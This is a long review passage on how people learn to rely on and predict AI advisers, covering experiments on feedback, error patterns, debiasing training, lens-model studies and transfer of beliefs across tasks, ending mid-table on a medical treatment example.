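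Feedback increased the weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by at most about half as much, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Feedback therefore had a more dependable effect, though the confidence intervals overlap. Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback and charts strengthened or weakened each other's effects, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction.

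People's final estimates improved much less. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.05 in the second, where the change was not significant.

Ahn and colleagues attribute this to extreme revisions. With feedback, people moved past the AI's estimate in 21 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent without it, and away from the estimate in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent. These revisions can explain only part of the result. On average, people gained more from the AI the further they moved in the direction of its estimate, up to about twice the distance to it. Moving away from the estimate hurt, but few people did so.

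A simpler reason is that a moderate increase in reliance changes each estimate very little. Suppose a person starts at 40 percent, the AI estimates 60 percent, and feedback raises the weight the person gives the AI's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. The person's final estimate rises from 50 to 52 percent. That reduces the error by 2 points if the couple matches and increases it by 2 points if they don't. If the AI moves people's estimates in the right direction 70 percent of the time, the average gain is 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.8 points.

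In both Ahn and colleagues' study and Jones and colleagues' study, feedback made people rely more on an AI with a good record. The speed-dating AI was right about 79 percent of the time on data not used in its training, and it was more accurate than the participants on average, so they had reason to rely on it more. But people could not tell from its record which couples it would get wrong, and they needed to know that to do better than the AI.

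Participants also read too much into single results. One bad result is weak evidence about the accuracy of an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, but when following the AI's advice had made an estimate worse, participants gave the advice less weight for the next couple of estimates, and their errors increased.

### Error patterns that people can and can't find

Feedback can teach people which advice to reject if the AI's errors follow a pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could either accept its judgment, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but earned nothing. They learned the result each time.

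If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays off when:

0.04 × p − 0.16 × (1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8

The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not judge an object themselves. They could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

Players' choices came closer to the best possible ones over time. For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. This player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those. After another mistake on a red one, the player realized that color didn't matter and made no more errors.

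Players earned more when one rule, such as "red and square", covered all the errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Randomness in the errors mattered even more. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a dissertation that includes the same study, also tested partly random errors. The share of players who made the best choice rose to 100 percent over the game when errors fell on only one side of the boundary between good and bad cases, but stayed near 50 percent when they fell on both sides. Users may therefore find it very hard to learn what to expect from a chatbot that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, even if they see the result after every use.

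These results probably overstate how well people learn. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, but some of them may have tried and failed to find the pattern. A real task would also have far more features than a colored shape. Each condition had only 25 players, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

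### The number and difficulty of the errors people see

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people lower their estimate of an AI's ability more after it fails an easy problem than after it fails a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether failing easy problems also makes people use an AI less (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026).

In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. They guessed whether each attempt would succeed and then saw the result. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid exactly what that chance was worth to them.

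People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. The results did not support the hypothesis about difficulty, since average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues also found no evidence for their prediction that difficulty would matter more when there were several errors. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones, so difficulty may affect what people think of AI more than whether they pay to use it.

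The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. A person who expected the success rate to continue, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. That bid falls by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by only 6. Part of the gap may be reasonable. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's, and some may have disliked the risk of losing money. But the gap could also mean that people learned only part of what they could have from the ten results.

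Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an AI that fails at easy tasks as long as they can see the pattern. They arranged the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made both patterns about equally easy to notice. People may react differently when errors on easy tasks appear among many unrelated tasks, as in ordinary use.

### Advice of unknown quality

People seem to learn very little from long experience if they aren't told the results. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) For each photograph, participants stated how likely this was, read an AI's advice that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. They then went on to the next photograph without being told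 the answer. The AI was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people's first judgments and 66 percent for their revised ones.

People's responses to the advice did not change over the session. Similarly, in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, reliance stayed the same across conversations when people received no feedback.

Telling people how accurate the AI was made little difference. Half the participants read its overall accuracy and saw in every round how often it recognized people over and under 21. They revised their estimates much as the other half did, and their final judgments were no more accurate. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the other half.

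Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for how far people should have moved:

new odds = old odds × (how often the AI gives this advice when it is true / how often it gives it when it is false)

The AI labeled 83 percent of people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30 percent of those who weren't, so this advice should multiply a participant's odds that a person is over 21 by about 2.8. A participant who starts at 45 percent should move to about 69 percent, but those who started near there moved up only about 8 points. A participant who starts at 2.5 percent should move to less than 7 percent, but those who started that low moved to 32 percent on average.

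People therefore revised their judgments too little when they were unsure and seemingly too much when they were confident. The calculation assumes that their confidence was justified and that their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Confident participants were probably wrong more often than they thought, which would justify some of their larger revisions. But overconfidence can't explain why unsure participants, who had the most to gain from advice, used it so little.

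### Missing feedback and users who leave

Most users don't get feedback as prompt and clear as the feedback in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people often ask an AI about things they don't know, so they can't easily notice an error. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice. An applicant who gets no interview can't tell whether the AI wrote a bad cover letter or the job went to someone with more experience. Many questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a clear answer.

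Users who aren't told whether an AI's answers were correct may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people did this when they had little information about a model's performance. This method works if users are usually right. Jones and colleagues kept participants from relying on it by choosing questions so that participants had been wrong on half of the first four and the adviser agreed with them on half. They mention earlier studies in which people learned how good a human adviser was without feedback, partly from whether the adviser agreed with them. People may therefore learn somewhat more from everyday use than these experiments suggest, at least on subjects they know well.

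Another obstacle is that people who give up on an AI stop seeing its results. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and users quit if it gets at least two of its first three answers wrong. About 10 percent of them will quit by bad luck:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Users who think an AI is poor and stop using it will not change their minds, because they will never see it do better. Users who overestimate an AI keep using it and can still find out that they were wrong. Where results are available, feedback should therefore correct too much trust more reliably than too little.

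These experiments could not show this effect because everyone kept receiving the AI's advice until the end. In Bansal and colleagues' game, players who rejected Marvin's judgment still found out whether it had been right. A real product could similarly show users, from time to time, how the AI would have handled a case they did themselves. That would help the parents who turned away from the chatbot Dewey after two odd answers, but only if they were willing to look at what it would have done.

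### When feedback can only show what the AI chose

When no choice is right for everyone, feedback can show what the AI chose but not whether it was correct. Showing the choice is more informative in one respect, because it gives users the exact answer they were trying to predict, such as the 49 of 100 tokens that GPT-4o gave away. Users who learn only that an answer was wrong still have to find the right one.

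The harder part is predicting what the AI will do next. In He and colleagues' study, people on average predicted 32 tokens for that game. Suppose they had then seen GPT-4o's choice and assumed that it always gives 49 percent. For the other dictator games, the table compares the error in their average predictions with the error this assumption would have produced.

| Game | Miss without feedback (tokens) | Miss if people assume 49 percent (tokens) |
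|---|---|---|
| Give from 300 tokens | 52 | 4 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets double | 31 | 15 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets half | 9 | 10 |

One example would have nearly eliminated the error in people's predictions when only the amount changed, and halved it when the recipient got double. It would have made predictions slightly worse when the recipient got half, and taught people nothing about how GPT-4o gambles.

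Real choices often reveal less than this. A traveler whose agent books a flight with a long layover sees the flight it chose, but not the ones it rejected. If a flight without the layover cost $400 more, many people would have chosen the same flight as the agent. If it cost only $10 more, the agent gives price far more weight than most travelers do. The traveler needs to see the alternatives to learn how the agent decides.

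None of the experiments above measured the effect of this kind of feedback. Popowski and colleagues came closest by having people practice predicting how algorithms ranked social media posts. But everyone received feedback on their practice guesses, so the study can't show how much the feedback helped. The algorithms also made no choices on a user's behalf.

A direct test could use He and colleagues' problems and a current model. The researchers would first run the model many times on each problem and keep only those in which it chooses differently from people, since otherwise there would be little error to correct. Participants would make their own choices and then predict the model's in a series of practice problems, with a bonus for accuracy. After each prediction, a third would see the model's choice, a third would see a randomly selected person's choice, and a third would see nothing.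 The group that saw people's choices would show whether any improvement came from information about the AI or just from having numbers to compare with.

Everyone would then predict the model's choices in new problems without feedback. Some of these problems would change only the amounts, some would change the rules, and some would be gambles if the practice problems had been dictator games. Participants would then decide for each new problem whether to let the model choose for them. The researchers would compare the model's choice with what each participant had said they wanted, to find out whether better predictions led to better delegation.

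The analysis should measure anthropomorphic projection and self-projection separately, since feedback might correct one and not the other. A test with about 150 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a fall of 0.15 in the self-projection slope, which is typically about 0.4. This estimate is based on the uncertainty in He and colleagues' comparison of frequent users with others. Detecting a smaller effect would require more people or more problems per person.

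## Debiasing research: which corrections of human judgment last and transfer

The experiments with AI advisers mostly lasted one session and used one kind of task, so they can't show whether a correction lasts for months or carries over to a different problem. Psychologists have studied both questions for about half a century in research on debiasing, the attempt to reduce systematic errors in human judgment. Their participants made judgments about general knowledge, other people, business risks and baseball teams, so applying the findings to AI users is extrapolation, except in the few experiments where people worked with an AI.

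### How the main techniques are meant to work

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) draws on four training procedures that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982. A trainer can tell people that a bias exists, tell them which way it pushes their judgment, give them feedback, or coach them at length. The table groups the first two as warnings and adds two techniques from other research: considering the opposite and feedback on cues.

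| Technique | Example | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "People are usually too sure of their answers" | People who know the direction of an error can adjust for it |
| Considering the opposite | Write down a reason why your answer may be wrong | It brings up evidence that a quick judgment leaves out |
| Outcome feedback | Find out after each forecast whether it came true | People notice errors and look for their cause |
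| Feedback on cues | Learn how strongly each clue predicts the result, or how heavily you relied on it | People give more weight to the clues that matter |
| Training with practice | Solve problems that provoke the bias, see your own errors, try again | People learn to recognize when they need a correction |

People tend to think they are less biased than their peers, so they may agree with a warning about bias but assume it applies to someone else. Asking them to consider the opposite avoids this problem because they don't have to admit to a bias. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they first wrote down a reason against the answer they had chosen. Writing down a reason in its favor did not help.

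### Training people to be less sure

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to improve people's calibration over 11 sessions. In each session, participants made 200 probability judgments and then got detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

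Koriat and colleagues suggest that people had learned a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported. Suppose someone is right on only 75 percent of the answers they call 90 percent certain. They can fix this by saying "75 percent" instead, without getting any better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On an easier task, where their "90 percent" answers are right 90 percent of the time, the same habit would make them too cautious.

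If this explanation holds for AI users, one round of results might be enough to correct their overall expectation of how often a system is right. More rounds of the same feedback might not teach them which answers to check, and the corrected expectation would be wrong for any task where the system does better or worse.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, doubt that training should aim for calibration. They show that people who don't learn the results as they go should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. For example, a forecaster might give each of ten neighboring towns a 70 percent chance of rain on the same day. It will probably rain in all of them or in none, so the forecasts will look badly calibrated even if 70 percent was a reasonable estimate. The same would happen to a user who gave an AI a 70 percent chance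 of correctly answering each of ten questions that all depended on one fact. The objection is weaker when people judge hundreds of unrelated questions.

### One session, tested two or three months later

In each of two experiments, Morewedge and colleagues compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour and covered the same three biases. The video defined the biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbor or cleared an employer of a crime, making decisions that tended to provoke the biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been, learned ways to avoid the biases and practiced on new problems.

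The researchers tested people before the training, immediately afterward, and again online, 8 weeks later in one experiment and 12 weeks later in the other. In all, 481 people completed the laboratory session and 388 completed the later test. The table gives standardized effect sizes, for which 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, later | Video, same day | Video, later |
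|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explaining behavior by character, not circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Looking for evidence that confirms a belief | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Staying too close to the first number considered | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
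| Judging probability by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects for so little training, but neither experiment had an untrained group. Some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test before, or from knowing that the study was about bias. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. The game did better overall, though it took twice as long.

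People who could recognize biases did not necessarily avoid them. In the first experiment, the video raised scores on a test of knowledge about the three biases from about 36 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised them only to 59. But the game immediately reduced biased answers by 46 percent, compared with 19 percent for the video.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to kinds of problems the game had not taught. They measured the search for confirming evidence with six kinds of problems, three of which appeared in the game. Eight weeks later, the effect was 0.24 on the kinds that players had practiced and 0.65 on the others. This is strong evidence of transfer only if the game taught none of the other three kinds, and it may have taught one. For one of those three, the 2015 article cites a 1968 paper by Peter Wason, the source of a well-known logic puzzle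 with four cards. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) lists that puzzle among the problems the game teaches.

### Projecting one's own views onto others

The bias most similar to projecting oneself onto an AI is assuming that other people think and feel as one does. Training against this bias wore off more than training against the other five. The game's effect halved within 12 weeks, and the video's almost disappeared. A lesson on self-projection might therefore need repeating, especially if people only watch or read it.

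This training did not involve AI, but there is some reason to think it would help with AI too. In a study by He and colleagues, people projected their own tastes onto an AI about as much as onto other people, which suggests that the same habit could cause both errors.

The right amount of correction differs between predicting people and predicting AI, however. A person's own taste is some evidence of what other people like, so ignoring it completely would make predictions about them less accurate. But it is no evidence of what an AI will choose if the AI has been told nothing about that person. A lesson about AI could therefore teach users to leave their own preferences out of the forecast altogether.

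Training users to stop projecting their own tastes onto an AI would not make every user's forecast more accurate. According to the belief model that He and colleagues fitted for the 100-token dictator game, someone who gives ten tokens more than average predicts a gift of about 35 tokens from GPT-4o, and someone who gives ten fewer than average predicts about 28. Without self-projection, both would predict about 32. GPT-4o gave 49, so the less generous person's forecast would improve. The more generous person's would get worse, because projecting their own generosity had partly offset their tendency to underestimate GPT-4o's gift. The training would therefore also have to tell users what the AI does.

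### A business case that students did not know was a test

Critics of debiasing training have long suspected that people use what they have learned only when something reminds them of it. Sellier and colleagues tested this with graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered the students a free session with one of the games from the 2015 experiments and said it could improve their managerial decisions. In one of their regular courses, the students also had to solve a case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the game session and the case, and nobody mentioned a connection between them.

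In the case, each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race or withdraw. The story and the possible winnings favored racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature. Students could see this only by comparing two charts, one of past races with engine failures and one of races without. A student looking for reasons to race could easily stop after the first chart, which was inconclusive on its own.

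Racing was the worse choice, but 58.8 percent of the 182 students who had already played the game still chose it, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who had not. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 24. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports in its journal abstract that trained students were 19 percent less likely to make the worse choice. The accepted manuscript gives 29 percent, which doesn't match its own results.

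The students had chosen their own training dates, so the trained group may have been better at such problems to begin with. Its members scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people think past an obvious but wrong answer. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this test, grades and work experience, and the effect remained. They also compared only the students who had played the game within a day before or after the case, since these students had presumably signed up for similar reasons. The difference was larger among these 50 people: 50 percent of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86 percent of the untrained.

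It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Of the 57 students who had played the game at least 43 days earlier, 63.2 percent chose to race, compared with 56.8 percent of those trained within the previous 11 days. The difference was not significant, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect had not weakened. But the group of 57 is small, and comparing it with the untrained students gives a result consistent with anything from a 24-point benefit to a 6-point harm.

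The training may also have made students more cautious without improving their reasoning. Withdrawing was both the correct choice and the cautious one, so either change would have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not explain the effect, but confidence in a decision is not the same as willingness to take risks. A companion case in which racing was correct would have distinguished better reasoning from greater caution. Studies of AI training have the same problem if the AI's advice is always wrong in the final test, because someone who has become suspicious of all AI advice will do as well as someone who has learned where it fails.

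The students' written reasons suggest a change in how they thought. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), though not significantly more against it. But the students may have written these arguments to justify a choice they had already made. In a later article for PsyPost, a psychology news site, the researchers noted that the evidence came from a single field experiment and called for replication in other settings.

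### Learning from results and learning the rule

Forecasters often have to combine several clues, such as a baseball team's batting and pitching records. Psychologists describe this with the lens model, which treats both the forecast and the actual result as weighted sums of the same clues, or cues. Its main equation is:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and results. Re measures how well the cues predict the result, and Rs measures how consistently the forecaster uses them. G measures how closely the forecaster's weights match the true ones. C captures anything else the forecasts and results share, such as a cue the researchers left out.

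*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these figures from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, G was 0.81, Re was 0.79 and Rs was 0.80. Their product is about 0.51, close to the average r of 0.55. So people who weighted the cues roughly correctly and fairly consistently still made quite imperfect forecasts, partly because the cues themselves predicted the outcomes imperfectly.

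The model also applies to someone predicting an AI, with the AI's choice as the result. If a traveler expects a booking agent to consider layovers but the agent considers only price, G is low. A high r doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, because constant errors don't affect a correlation. People who always predicted 17 tokens too few in a dictator game could still have an r of 1. Researchers who used only r would miss much of the anthropomorphic projection that He and colleagues found.

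Researchers have compared three kinds of information that might help a forecaster improve:

- Outcome feedback gives the result of each case.
- Task information gives the true relationship between the cues and the result, for example that pitching matters twice as much as batting.
- Cognitive information tells forecasters how they themselves have been weighting the cues.

Papers define "cognitive feedback" differently. In their 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor use the term for a package that includes task information, while Karelaia and Hogarth use it only for information about the forecaster's own judgments.

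The 1989 review concluded that task information was the useful part of the feedback. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested this with 133 students who predicted how many games major league baseball teams had won. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback, or none, and repeated the task. Every group that got task information did better than the group without feedback, in both correlation and accuracy. Students who learned only how they had been weighting the cues did no better than those who got no feedback, and adding this to task information brought no further gain. The students rated all kinds of feedback as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components,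 display format, and elaboration on performance*, got the same result with 323 students. Showing the information as graphs instead of numbers made little difference.

Karelaia and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion across many studies. In 163 tasks where people could learn, r rose by 0.18 on average between the first and last block of judgments. G × Rs, the part of performance that depends on the forecaster, improved more when people had task information, but the researchers found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive information helped. This comparison is weaker than a single randomized experiment because the studies differed in many other ways. G × Rs rose by 0.35 with task information but also by 0.28 with no feedback, and task information was not among the factors that clearly predicted a larger gain in r.

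In the experiments with AI advisers, people who saw outcome feedback followed a reliable adviser more than an unreliable one. This is compatible with the lens model findings, because those participants only had to learn whether the adviser was usually right. In a lens model task, people must work out how much weight to give several cues at once, from results that also vary by chance. Adelman (1981) found that feedback about cues worked better than outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the result perfectly, as long as the subject matter gave no hint about which cues mattered.

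For someone who delegates to an AI, a behavior description such as "this agent minimizes price and ignores travel time" is task information. Such a description may teach people more than a series of finished bookings, since Karelaia and Hogarth's review found some benefit from task information and no evidence of benefit from outcome feedback. But the baseball experiments did not test whether learning transfers to a new rule. The students applied the information to the task it described, whereas a new version of an AI model may weigh the same cues differently.

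### Quick feedback and misleading feedback

Whether people learn from experience also depends on the setting. Robin Hogarth calls a setting "kind" if feedback is quick, accurate and representative of the cases a person will face. In a "wicked" setting, feedback is late, missing or misleading. For example, a waiter who believes that badly dressed customers leave small tips may serve them carelessly and then get small tips. This feedback is immediate but misleading, because it seems to confirm the waiter's belief when the careless service caused the small tips.

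Weather forecasters work in a kind setting, since they predict rain every day and soon see whether it falls. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters' rain predictions are well calibrated, but that forecasters are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Years of excellent feedback on rain apparently hadn't taught them the limits of their knowledge on other subjects.

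A programmer who runs an AI's code after every request is in a fairly kind setting, while someone who asks an AI for career advice is in a wicked one. But quick results can mislead programmers too. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that a model may perform differently on data unlike its training data, so feedback from one set of cases is an unreliable guide to another. A programmer who has tested an AI only on short scripts may still be wrong about how it will handle a large program, despite plenty of fast, accurate feedback.

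### Short lessons for AI users

Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how lessons about machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on machine learning models, in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*.

People who overestimate their own skill may reject advice that is better than their judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that corrected people's view of how well they did at a task, rather than their view of the AI. It made their self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves then used the AI's advice more appropriately. But it may have made reliance less appropriate among people who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because they gained confidence and began to reject good advice. An average over all participants could hide such harm.

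General technical knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from trusting an AI too much. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning, and found that people at every level trusted a model's recommendations when they should not have. The participants read about situations online and faced no real consequences, so they may have had little reason to be careful.

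Lessons about AI can also succeed without teaching people to predict what a system will do. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) studied how interactive simulations affect learning about fairness, bias in language models and whether a dataset represents the people it describes, using 605 participants. Someone can understand these ideas and still not know how a given chatbot will divide money or where it makes mistakes. Similarly, the bias video taught people to recognize biases better than the game did but reduced the biases less.

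*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that literacy programs give the public reports on how particular models are likely to behave, to correct how people generalize from one answer to another. It notes that 85 percent accuracy on MMLU, a standard test for language models, means little to an everyday user. The proposal is untested, but the reports would contain task information, which helped students predict baseball results when feedback on their own judgments did not.

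## Tests of transfer across tasks, decisions and model versions

People can apply what they learn about an AI system's behavior to new cases of the same task, to a different task or decision, or to a different model. For example, a user who learns that an assistant miscounts items in long lists might expect the same mistake with another list, with a spreadsheet, or from the next version of the assistant.

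Most experiments test people only on new cases of the same task. To test transfer, researchers would have to teach people about one task and test them on another. Cabrera and colleagues tried behavior descriptions in three domains, and Mozannar and colleagues tried onboarding in two tasks, but people in both studies always learned about the task they were going to do. Very few researchers have followed the same people from task to task or through a change of model, and those who did taught people through feedback, not with model cards, descriptions or example outputs.

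### One AI, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju report the most direct test of transfer between tasks. They had 240 American adults use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day of travel and answer questions about images. The assistant was right on 30 percent of the grammar items, 60 percent of the travel plans and 90 percent of the image questions. Everyone did ten items of each task, for 7,200 trials in all, and each task came first, second and third equally often.

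Participants either answered each item themselves or left it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right. They also gave an estimate before each task began, so the researchers could compare participants' estimates at the end of one task with those at the start of the next.

People carried part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. When their belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their expectation for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If one participant finished a task believing that the AI was 85 percent accurate and another finished it believing 45 percent, they would begin the next task 12 to 17 points apart on average, even though both faced the same task with the same AI.

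The researchers treat zero carry-over as the rational standard because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is probably too strict, because participants knew they were using the same assistant, and doing well at one task is some evidence that an assistant is good in general.

Some of the apparent carry-over may also reflect lasting differences between people. Participants who generally trusted automation expected more from the AI before every task, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale. They would tend to report high expectations at the end of one task and the start of the next even if they had learned nothing in between. The main analysis, which produced the lower figure of 3 points, partly corrects for this by giving each participant a separate baseline.

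The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task is a cleaner measure of experience because it depended on the order of tasks, which the researchers randomized. It predicted what people expected next, but no longer did when the analysis also included their beliefs. So people seem to have carried over their experience through the beliefs they formed from it.

In this experiment, someone who had correctly learned that the AI was excellent with images could carry that belief over to grammar and expect too much, because the AI did worse than chance there. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance and fixed its accuracy on each task, so the figures don't show how well current models check grammar.

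### How far one result should move a forecast

The experiment also measured how much people learned within each task, using a standard from Bayesian statistics. This treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations:

expected accuracy = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the starting belief, S is the number of imagined observations it is based on, and c and f are the AI's successes and failures since then. Suppose a user's starting belief is equivalent to seeing 8 successes and 2 failures, so that p is 80 percent and S is 10. After one error, the expected accuracy is 8/11, or about 73 percent. A user who lowers their estimate by only half as much ends up at about 76 percent.

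The researchers estimated S from participants' own answers. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80 percent and would go to 82 after a success or 73 after an error has an S of about ten, meaning the belief carries as much weight as ten observations. A more stubborn person has a larger S, and the formula then requires smaller changes. Even with this allowance for strong opinions, people moved only about half as far as the formula required, with estimates ranging from 0.47 to 0.52 of the Bayesian step.

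The shortfall grows over a whole task. If the AI gets three of ten grammar items right, the user who started at 80 percent should end at (8 + 3)/20, or 55 percent. Someone who updates by half as much after each item ends at 67.5 percent. The AI is right 30 percent of the time, so the first user overestimates it by 25 points and the second by 37.5.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the average combines two very different responses. After 67 percent of trials, people's stated belief did not change. When it did change, it moved about 95 percent as far as the formula required.

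Rounding alone could produce this pattern, so it does not prove that people learn correctly whenever they learn. If everyone should lower their estimate by 10 points but lowers it by 5 and reports only multiples of ten, about half the reports would stay the same and the rest would fall by 10. The reports that changed would look perfectly Bayesian. Biswas and colleagues accept that rounding, fatigue or small unreported changes may explain some of the unchanged answers, and present the 95 percent figure only as a description of the reports.

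Some participants gave the same estimate of the AI's accuracy throughout each task. Their starting estimates were about as accurate as other participants', and the results they saw were at least as surprising. But by the end of a task, their stated estimates were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else.

People were more likely to change their estimate when a result was far from what they had expected. A user who doesn't take in ordinary results may benefit more from a different display than from seeing more results. Both papers suggest showing a running total, such as how many of the AI's last ten answers were right, but neither tests one.

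### Expecting one general ability

Applying beliefs about an AI from one task to another makes more sense if an AI that does well on one task tends to do well on others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people expect this pattern more from AI than from other people, and still expect it after seeing evidence against it.

In one experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person, and they earned a bonus if the second estimate was accurate. Two-thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers chose AI systems that had scored about as well as the human players in each topic, so that differences between estimates for AI and for people would reflect participants' expectations,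 not actual performance.

Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher (out of 12) than they estimated for themselves, and expected another person to score only 0.8 points higher. With feedback, estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed little. At the end, people still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points higher than human players who had done equally well.

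Kelly and colleagues analyzed the estimates with a model in which the expected score depends on the difference between perceived ability and perceived difficulty. One version gave each player a single ability, and another gave each player a separate ability for every topic. The second version predicted held-out estimates better, so people did notice that an AI was stronger in some topics than in others. But the abilities they attributed to AI were much more closely correlated between topics than those they attributed to people. In the actual scores, the correlation between topics was similar for AI and people.

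This can mislead users. After the first round with the weaker AI systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had been underestimating the AI in mathematics and video games. They had learned correctly that the AI was worse on average than they had thought, but this made their forecasts for those two topics worse. Even in the last round, their estimates still differed too little between topics.

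Each participant saw only four results per topic, and each group had only about 34 people. The AI systems were also much weaker than current ones. The pattern still fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found with school mathematics, where people judged ChatGPT as if it had a single level of ability.

### What past behavior cannot settle

Better teaching can't remove every error in users' predictions, because an AI's past behavior may fit several predictions about what it will do next. If the cheapest flight on a route is always the fastest, a booking agent that minimizes price and one that minimizes travel time will choose the same flights. A traveler who has seen only those bookings can't tell which agent they have.

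Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can know about an AI's decisions in a changed setting. They assume that the AI always picks the option it expects to work best and is right about the effects of its decisions in the original setting. The observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve and has seen its decisions and their results in that setting, which is far more than most users know.

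Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The table gives the results for five equally common kinds of patient.

| Blood pressure | Kinds of patient | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 3 | 1 | 1 |

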